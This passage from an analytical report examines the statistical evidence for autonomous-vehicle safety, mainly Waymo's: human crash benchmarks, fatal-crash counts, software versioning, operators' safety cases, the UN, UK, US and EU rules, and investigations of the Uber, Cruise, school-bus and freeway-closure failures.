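Needless braking by a guard can cause rear-end crashes. In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, though the uncertainty range includes no difference. These figures show no sign that false alarms are causing many collisions, but they don't measure how often the cars brake without cause.

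### Matching the human benchmark

A fair comparison counts the same kind of event for autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Until June 2025, American operators had to report almost any physical contact, while human crash records come mostly from police reports. Waymo therefore compares crashes by severity. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

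The benchmark also needs to use the same unit as an operator's record, which counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as the benchmark would make a fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

Waymo then restricts the human data to passenger vehicles in the same counties and leaves out freeways. Finally, it weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there, a method set out in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

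The weighting can make a large difference, as in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and that of Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urbanised area, is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and weighting the benchmark towards dense streets probably explains most of the remaining factor of 3.6. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% on its own benchmark and 76% in the IIHS data. Both reductions are large, but an assessor who wanted a precise figure would have to decide which human drivers Waymo's cars replace.

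The IIHS researchers handled minor crashes differently, by reading the narratives in federal crash reports up to the end of 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Two of the three authors had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They judged 22% of 736 eligible incidents across several companies to be possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, and the researchers say that reading narratives will become impractical as fleets grow.

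### What critics dispute

Many critics accept the reduction in crashes but object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects in its title. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below the human average does not make a vehicle safe, because that average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

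Some studies use narrower benchmarks than all human-driven vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used professional drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark. Test vehicles with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers, whose rate was well below other estimates for human ride-hailing. Any driverless fleet would look less impressive against this benchmark, but the comparison included only about a million early driverless miles for Waymo.

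Another difficulty is that nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so fewer people could be hurt. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the ones with passengers aboard, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 81%. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of the reduction, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

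Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) points out that injuries have not fallen in the cities where Waymo operates. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, a rise of 0.4% (2.6% in the article). Deaths rose from 26 to 27. These totals are weak evidence about Waymo because its cars drive a small share of the city's miles, but they are a fair response to the claim that the fleet has already made the city safer.

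Robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a ride that replaces a train journey or a walk replaces no human driving, so its risk is added to the total. Waymo argues instead that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which is the wrong calculation.

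### What the mileage supports for fatal crashes

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low to show a statistically significant difference. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have prepared local benchmarks for such a comparison in 50 urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*. Other published figures already allow a rough calculation.

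The event here is a fatal crash in which a driverless Waymo vehicle hit something or was hit, regardless of who caused it. At least two occurred before July 2026. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports the other, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another driver then hit him. Waymo counts three crashes with serious injury or death in total, so the third could also have been fatal.

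Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would be expected to have about six in its 271.3 million miles. It would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so a count of two just misses the usual 95% standard for showing a lower rate than human drivers. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles if the count is two and 2.9 if it is three.

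With two events, the fleet would have needed 286 million miles to show a rate below the human benchmark. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death in Dallas in August. Three events would require about 352 million miles, which the fleet would have reached around the end of November 2026 at its pace in the first half of the year. The comparison would still be limited because the benchmark comes from earlier years, covers only four of the cities, and isn't weighted for the streets where Waymo drives.

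The similarity between 271.3 million miles and RAND's 275 million is misleading. With two deaths, RAND's formula requires about 578 million miles. The formula also uses a national rate that counts each death once across all vehicles' miles, whereas a fleet's record includes the whole death even if the crash involved two or three vehicles.

If the comparison counted only crashes that Waymo's vehicles caused, the human rate would also have to exclude drivers who were involved but not at fault. If Waymo's vehicles caused none, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. If half of the human drivers involved were at fault, the human rate would also be 1.1, and the result would again be borderline.

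The definition matters even more to an assessor who starts from a prior. In the invented example, the prior confidence was 85.5% that the vehicle would have at most 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per mile, counting only hazards that it failed to handle. With a floor of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, two fatal involvements in 271.3 million miles would leave 5% conservative confidence that the rate is below the human rate. But software cannot prevent some involvements, such as a stationary car being hit at high speed. If these unavoidable involvements occur once in 200 million miles, adding that rate to both the goal and the floor raises the confidence to 97%. The assessor would have to establish the unavoidable rate from human crash data beforehand, because a figure chosen after seeing the two crashes could be fitted to them.

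### Why injuries are easier to judge

Injury crashes are common enough to reveal even a small improvement. With 1,024 expected, a fleet only 10% safer than human drivers would have about a 95% chance of showing it. Only six fatal crashes are expected, so a fleet twice as safe would have only a 20% chance of showing it, and a fleet five times as safe about 66%. The expected number of serious-injury crashes falls between these, at 58, and three occurred. If the benchmark is right, that supports a reduction of at least 87%, with 95% confidence.

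Fatal crashes have probably not fallen by the same 95% as serious ones. If they had, Waymo would have expected about 0.3 fatal involvements, and the chance of two or more would be only 4%. A likely explanation is that a careful vehicle avoids most of the crashes it could cause or prevent, so violent crashes caused by others make up a larger share of those that remain. An assessor therefore needs a separate argument to infer a reduction in deaths from a reduction in injuries.

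### What software updates do to the count

All these calculations pool every software version. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle-safety research. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's past effect, but not necessarily for supporting a claim about the version now on the road. In January 2026 a federal crash report listed Waymo's software as version 10, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), and a June report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut listed version 11.

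If each version had to establish its own record, showing a fatal-crash rate no higher than the human one would take at least 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about eight months at the pace of Waymo's fleet in early 2026. The same test for serious injuries would take 14 million miles, or 25 days. Waymo could check serious injuries separately for each major version, but a version replaced after six months would not have driven enough miles to test its fatal-crash rate.

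The pooled rate can also hide changes over time. Waymo reports 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in its first 71.1 million miles, which leaves about 46 for the next 200 million, less than half the earlier rate. Better software may explain the drop, but the mix of cities also changed, and the counting rules may have changed too.

Miles driven on earlier software count in full only if the new version is certainly no worse. That is hard to assume while federal investigators are asking whether a Waymo update fixed the fault it was meant to fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*). Waymo's expansion onto freeways raises the same problem because it changes the operational profile. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides separate freeway benchmarks, but these will help only once the fleet has driven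 enough freeway miles.

### What the operators' safety cases contain

Before each release, Waymo decides whether the new version is safe enough by checking it against acceptance criteria covering the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. The top-level claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". A separate safety case covers whether this process is adequate. Waymo uses its crash record only after release, as a check. Waymo (2026) refers readers to a paper containing the criteria.

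Waymo's public outline of the safety case gives no prior, no target failure rate and no probability that redundant parts fail together. Its reasoning resembles the use of a prior based on similar products, because Waymo says good results on the road build confidence in the process that approves later releases. But each past release would need well over 100 million miles of its own before it could count as a success in limiting fatal crashes.

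Waymo's simulations of its software in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, could supply a number. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If human drivers are equally often in each position, applying these results to the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles gives about 0.2, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per mile. This could serve as an engineering goal, but not yet with much confidence, because the reconstructions contain only crashes that human drivers had and cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

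Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and its five supporting claims are that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Redundancy belongs mainly under "fail-safe", which covers how the vehicle behaves when something breaks. The framework treats redundancy as a reason to believe that the truck can still reach a safe state after a failure, and does not multiply the failure rates of the redundant parts. This avoids falsely assuming that the parts fail independently, but readers cannot tell how much safety Aurora thinks the redundancy provides.

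### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye uses a more explicitly numerical argument, described earlier. It multiplies the error rates of separate sensing subsystems and allows joint failures to be up to *c* times as frequent as that product. It uses no prior on the failure rate, so the estimate depends entirely on *c* and the test results for each subsystem.

Suppose that two subsystems each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If they are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that half of each subsystem's failures occur in the same small part of its driving, such as dense spray at night. Even if the failures are otherwise independent, *c* rises quickly as that part gets smaller:

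| Share of driving with half of all failures | *c* | Hours between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no concentration) | 1 | 100 million |
| 10% | 2.8 | 36 million |
| 1% | 25 | 4 million |
| 0.1% | 250 | 400,000 |

At 25 miles per hour, the national death rate in the RAND calculation is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. If every joint failure were fatal, a weakness shared by both subsystems in 1% of driving would therefore use up nearly all of the apparent safety margin, even though each subsystem could still pass its separate tests.

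To show that *c* is no higher than 25, developers must show that when one subsystem fails, the other also fails at most 0.25% of the time. That takes about 1,200 failures of the first subsystem in which the second keeps working, or 12 million hours of driving, slightly more than Waymo's whole record at the same average speed. Developers could collect failures faster by seeking out bad weather and glare, but they would have to weight the results by the operational profile.

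The result also depends on a hidden assumption about the unit of time. Multiplying the same subsystems' chances of failure per second instead of per hour gives a combined rate 3,600 times lower. The shorter unit is suitable if failures last a second, but it is far too optimistic if mud covers a sensor for an hour. Mobileye's separation of cameras from radar and lidar removes some shared causes of failure, but multiplying the probabilities is justified only with evidence that the separation removes nearly all such causes.

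### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185, covers the approval of passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled ones. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries outside the UN approval system can use. Participating countries may write it into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

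The UN rules require a safety case but set no overall failure rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation as requiring a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after deployment, and validation in simulation, on tracks and on roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, notes that the draft avoids a single performance threshold. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

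A manufacturer may therefore submit a prior and a posterior but does not have to. This flexibility suits a field without an agreed method, but it could lead two authorities to different conclusions from the same evidence. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

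Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall. The Act sets no failure rate and leaves detailed evidence requirements to later rules. Its standard is stricter than matching the average driver but harder to measure, for the reason Waymo gives about sober, attentive people. If careful drivers had half the average fatal-crash rate, the distance needed without a fatal crash would double from 136 million miles to 272 million.

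American federal regulation has traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and on regulators to investigate defects afterwards. The Standing General Order of 2021 requires operators to report crashes but does not require them to submit a safety case, a failure rate or mileage. The latest amendment, which Waymo (2025) dates to June 2025, raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so counts of minor crashes before and after that date are not comparable. Operators must still report injuries and airbag deployments.

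California has required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report crashes since 2014, and its utilities commission also collects mileage from driverless taxi services. Chen and Shladover used both sets of data to calculate crash rates for Waymo and its former rival Cruise. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules that would add a safety case to the permit process.

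The European Union comes closest to requiring a numerical safety target. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria and document a safety concept for the authorities to assess. A note in the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure for market introduction, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At 25 miles per hour, this figure equals one death in 250 million miles. The human rate in the RAND calculation is about 2.7 times higher. Demonstrating the figure by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night. A manufacturer that adopts it before launch therefore has to rely mostly on evidence from design, component tests and simulation.

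## Failures that the argument left out

Official investigations show how vehicles fail, which cannot be learned from crash rates alone. In most of the cases below, the sensors registered the hazard, and the failure came from what the software did next, from a guard that was switched off, or from a requirement that did not fit the situation.

### Tempe, March 2018

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was nearly 110 metres away. At 44 mph, it needed about 28 metres to stop with hard braking (7 m/s²). The software tracked an object there until the crash, but kept changing its label:

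| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
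| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which were the evidence that it was crossing the road. A detection score would have counted the wrong labels as errors but would not have shown that the earlier positions were lost. The designers also had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This hazard was not unusual, since the city later counted 66 pedestrians near the site in one day, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

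The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if that could still prevent the crash. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have cut this to about 17 mph, if the brakes had responded at once.

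The car also had a guard that might have saved her. Volvo's emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

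With that guard disabled, only the operator could correct the software's mistakes. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the driving time. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. A human supervisor may therefore catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes as the software improves, so a safety case cannot treat that share as fixed.

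### San Francisco, October 2023

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, dragging her 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

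The second movement was a recovery action, in which the software pulled the car over to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision in traffic but is dangerous with somebody under the car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent blamed three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own location wrong.

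The first two errors shared a cause. Just before the impact, the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar. The software classified the collision using its latest tracking data, so it wrongly identified a side impact. Multiplying the probability of losing track of a pedestrian by the probability of misclassifying a collision would have greatly understated the risk of both happening.

Two simple checks did help. One detected that something was in the space ahead and triggered braking, although the software had stopped reliably tracking a pedestrian. But it sent the command a quarter of a second before impact, and braking about half a second earlier would have avoided contact. The other detected a spinning wheel and ended the pullover, which might otherwise have continued for 30 metres.

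Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The requirements wrongly allowed the car to move after a collision without first establishing that nobody was trapped. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from remote staff.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The regulator said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, an omission Cruise acknowledged in a statement. An assessor who relies on an operator's incident reports therefore also needs a reason to believe they are complete.

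### School buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Using those predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

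Both requirements were reasonable, but the wrong one took priority. The conflict had no visible effect until Waymo changed another part of the software, so testing the new prediction method alone could have missed it. An assessor who assumed that the August version was no worse than the previous one would have been wrong about school buses, however good the earlier record was.

The crash record could not have revealed the fault either. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA estimated when it opened an investigation that October that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

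Waymo finished updating the 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was finished (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

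### Doubt about the argument itself

A calculated failure probability holds only if the argument behind it does. A safety case can include this doubt by splitting the ways in which its claim could be false:

doubt in the claim ≤ P(the argument is wrong) + P(the claim is false, if the argument is right).

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the claim is false whenever the argument is wrong. Suppose an argument gives 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver, and the assessor sees a 4% chance that the argument is wrong. The total doubt is then at most 4% + 5% = 9%, so the assessor can be only 91% confident.

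To get back to 95%, the developer would have to reduce the second term to 1%. In the invented example, this would raise the required distance from 150 million to about 360 million miles. If the chance that the argument is wrong were 5% or more, no distance would be enough. Clean test miles can reduce the 10% doubt about the simulator in that example, because it is part of the prior. They can't reduce the 4%, which covers errors that would undermine the miles as evidence, such as incomplete logs or test routes unlike the future ones.

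Doubt about the argument has an even larger effect on the expected number of deaths. Suppose the fatality rate is 10⁻⁹ per mile if the argument is right and 10⁻⁶ if it is wrong. The expected rate is

0.96 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.04 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile,

nearly four times the human rate. Making the vehicle ten times safer in the case where the argument is right would reduce this by only 2%. Halving the chance that the argument is wrong would almost halve it. The same applies to limiting the harm when it is wrong, for example by withdrawing vehicles quickly.

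### How Assurance 2.0 looks for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, is meant to reduce the first term by making gaps in the argument visible. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. For example, "the vehicle handles every hazard on our list" implies "the vehicle handles every hazard" only if the list is complete, and the claim that it is complete needs its own evidence. If the developer doesn't have that evidence yet, an unsupported claim that something is missing stays in the diagram as a reminder.

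The developer should also ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence e for a claim c is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

It is close to 1 for evidence that strongly supports the claim, close to 0 for evidence that would be about as likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim.

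For example, suppose the claim is that the school-bus remedy works. Suppose also that if it had failed, citations would continue at the old rate of about 12 in 14 million miles, and one in 1,000 of the cited passes would hit a child. Even with a failed remedy, there would be a 98.8% chance of driving 14 million miles without such a collision, so a collision-free record over that distance has a weight of only 0.006. A record without citations over the same distance would have a weight of almost 1, provided the police and schools were still watching as closely. Waymo's record since March is therefore relevant evidence, although it includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

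A third technique is the countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. In hindsight, the disabled emergency braking at Uber would have been an obvious place to start. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

Some doubts always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case as "indefeasible" if its authors have searched thoroughly for doubts, no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and they have examined each residual doubt and made a conscious decision about it. This is a useful discipline, but a conscious decision can still be a bad one. Uber had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's braking and expected the operator to intervene instead. But it lacked evidence that the operator would be watching the road, even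 though it had cameras that could have shown whether operators were doing so.

### Can anyone measure confidence in an argument?

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They changed the examples that the methods' inventors had used and showed that every method could give implausible results. The 4% in the example may therefore be false precision.

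Bloomfield and Rushby, who report this work, reply that their own case is much simpler. They judge separately whether the argument is sound. If every step is deductive and the supporting claims are independent, they multiply the confidence in each claim to get the confidence in the conclusion. Otherwise, they propose more cautious methods, including adding up the doubts. For twenty independent claims, each held with 99% confidence, multiplying gives 82% confidence in the conclusion, while adding the doubts gives at least 80%. To reach 95% by addition, each claim would need 99.75%.

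The reply addresses the arithmetic but doesn't explain where the 99% comes from. Few assessors could tell a claim that deserves 99% from one that deserves 99.75%, yet the conclusion depends on the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this. They do not generally recommend numerical values, and suggest terms such as "high" and "medium" for most claims. They also propose entering deliberately exaggerated numbers, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, to find which claims most affect the conclusion. This seems sound, because errors that would invalidate a final percentage can leave the ranking of weak points unchanged. A regulator should be much more wary of a safety case that reports 96% confidence when it needs 95%.

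### Hazards missing from the list

Assessors can use operators' recall records as a rough check on any claim that a hazard list is complete. Waymo has filed at least six recalls since the start of 2025. Besides the school-bus recall, they include one for collisions with chains and gates (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), one for flooded roads, two for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. An assessor who was 99% sure that the next version's list was complete would have to explain why it should be more complete than the earlier lists.

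Waymo's recalls weaken any claim of a very low failure rate that depends on having found every hazard. They do not show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. The filings on gates and school buses report no injuries, and Waymo's injury rate is far below the human benchmark.

A longer list of objects would only partly solve the problem. Waymo's software already had rules for stopping at school buses, but the hazard arose from two rules acting together. A list of 100 situations has 4,950 possible pairs, more than developers can examine by hand.

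### Leaving the design domain without noticing

A vehicle can use a map to check whether it is inside its permitted area, but temporary changes can make a permitted road unsuitable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on two days in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced new precautions. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Some failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

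These 13 entries happened on only three days, so they were not independent. Every car ran similar software and met similar closures. For the same reason, a large fleet can have many failures at once after a long clean record.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had updated every affected car by 29 June. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from state freeways after three more had entered construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The new recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

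A vehicle may detect unsuitable conditions and still respond wrongly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On the same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Such a restriction can take effect long before a software fix. In the school bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last update, and the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time.

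### Remote staff

Operators often rely on remote staff to help a car that cannot interpret a situation. In Austin on 12 January 2026, after the school-bus remedy, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was loading children, then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. No crash occurred. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause.

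The software fix could not have prevented this incident, because the car had already stopped and moved again only after it received the wrong answer. Remote staff act as a guard, so a safety case needs evidence of their coverage on the questions that cars send. These questions are probably harder than average, since cars send them when the software is uncertain about a scene. If each of 4,488 cars sent one safety-critical question a day and staff answered one in 1,000 wrongly, the fleet would receive four or five wrong answers a day on average.

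Remote staff can also respond too late. In the Cruise crash, they connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. They could have prevented the dragging only if the software had required the car to wait for them.

### Deliberate attack

None of these investigations involved an attack, so they provide no basis for estimating how often one might succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while the defender has to protect against all of them. They also report that existing assurance cases have had difficulties in security-focused applications.

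An attack would nevertheless invalidate calculations that average over the operational profile, because the attacker chooses the situation. In the earlier example with hard and easy demands, the component and guard failed together on about 0.008% of all demands but on 0.81% of the hard ones. An attacker who could produce hard demands at will would raise the chance of joint failure a hundredfold. An attacker who found a scene on which both always failed could use it repeatedly against every car running the same software.
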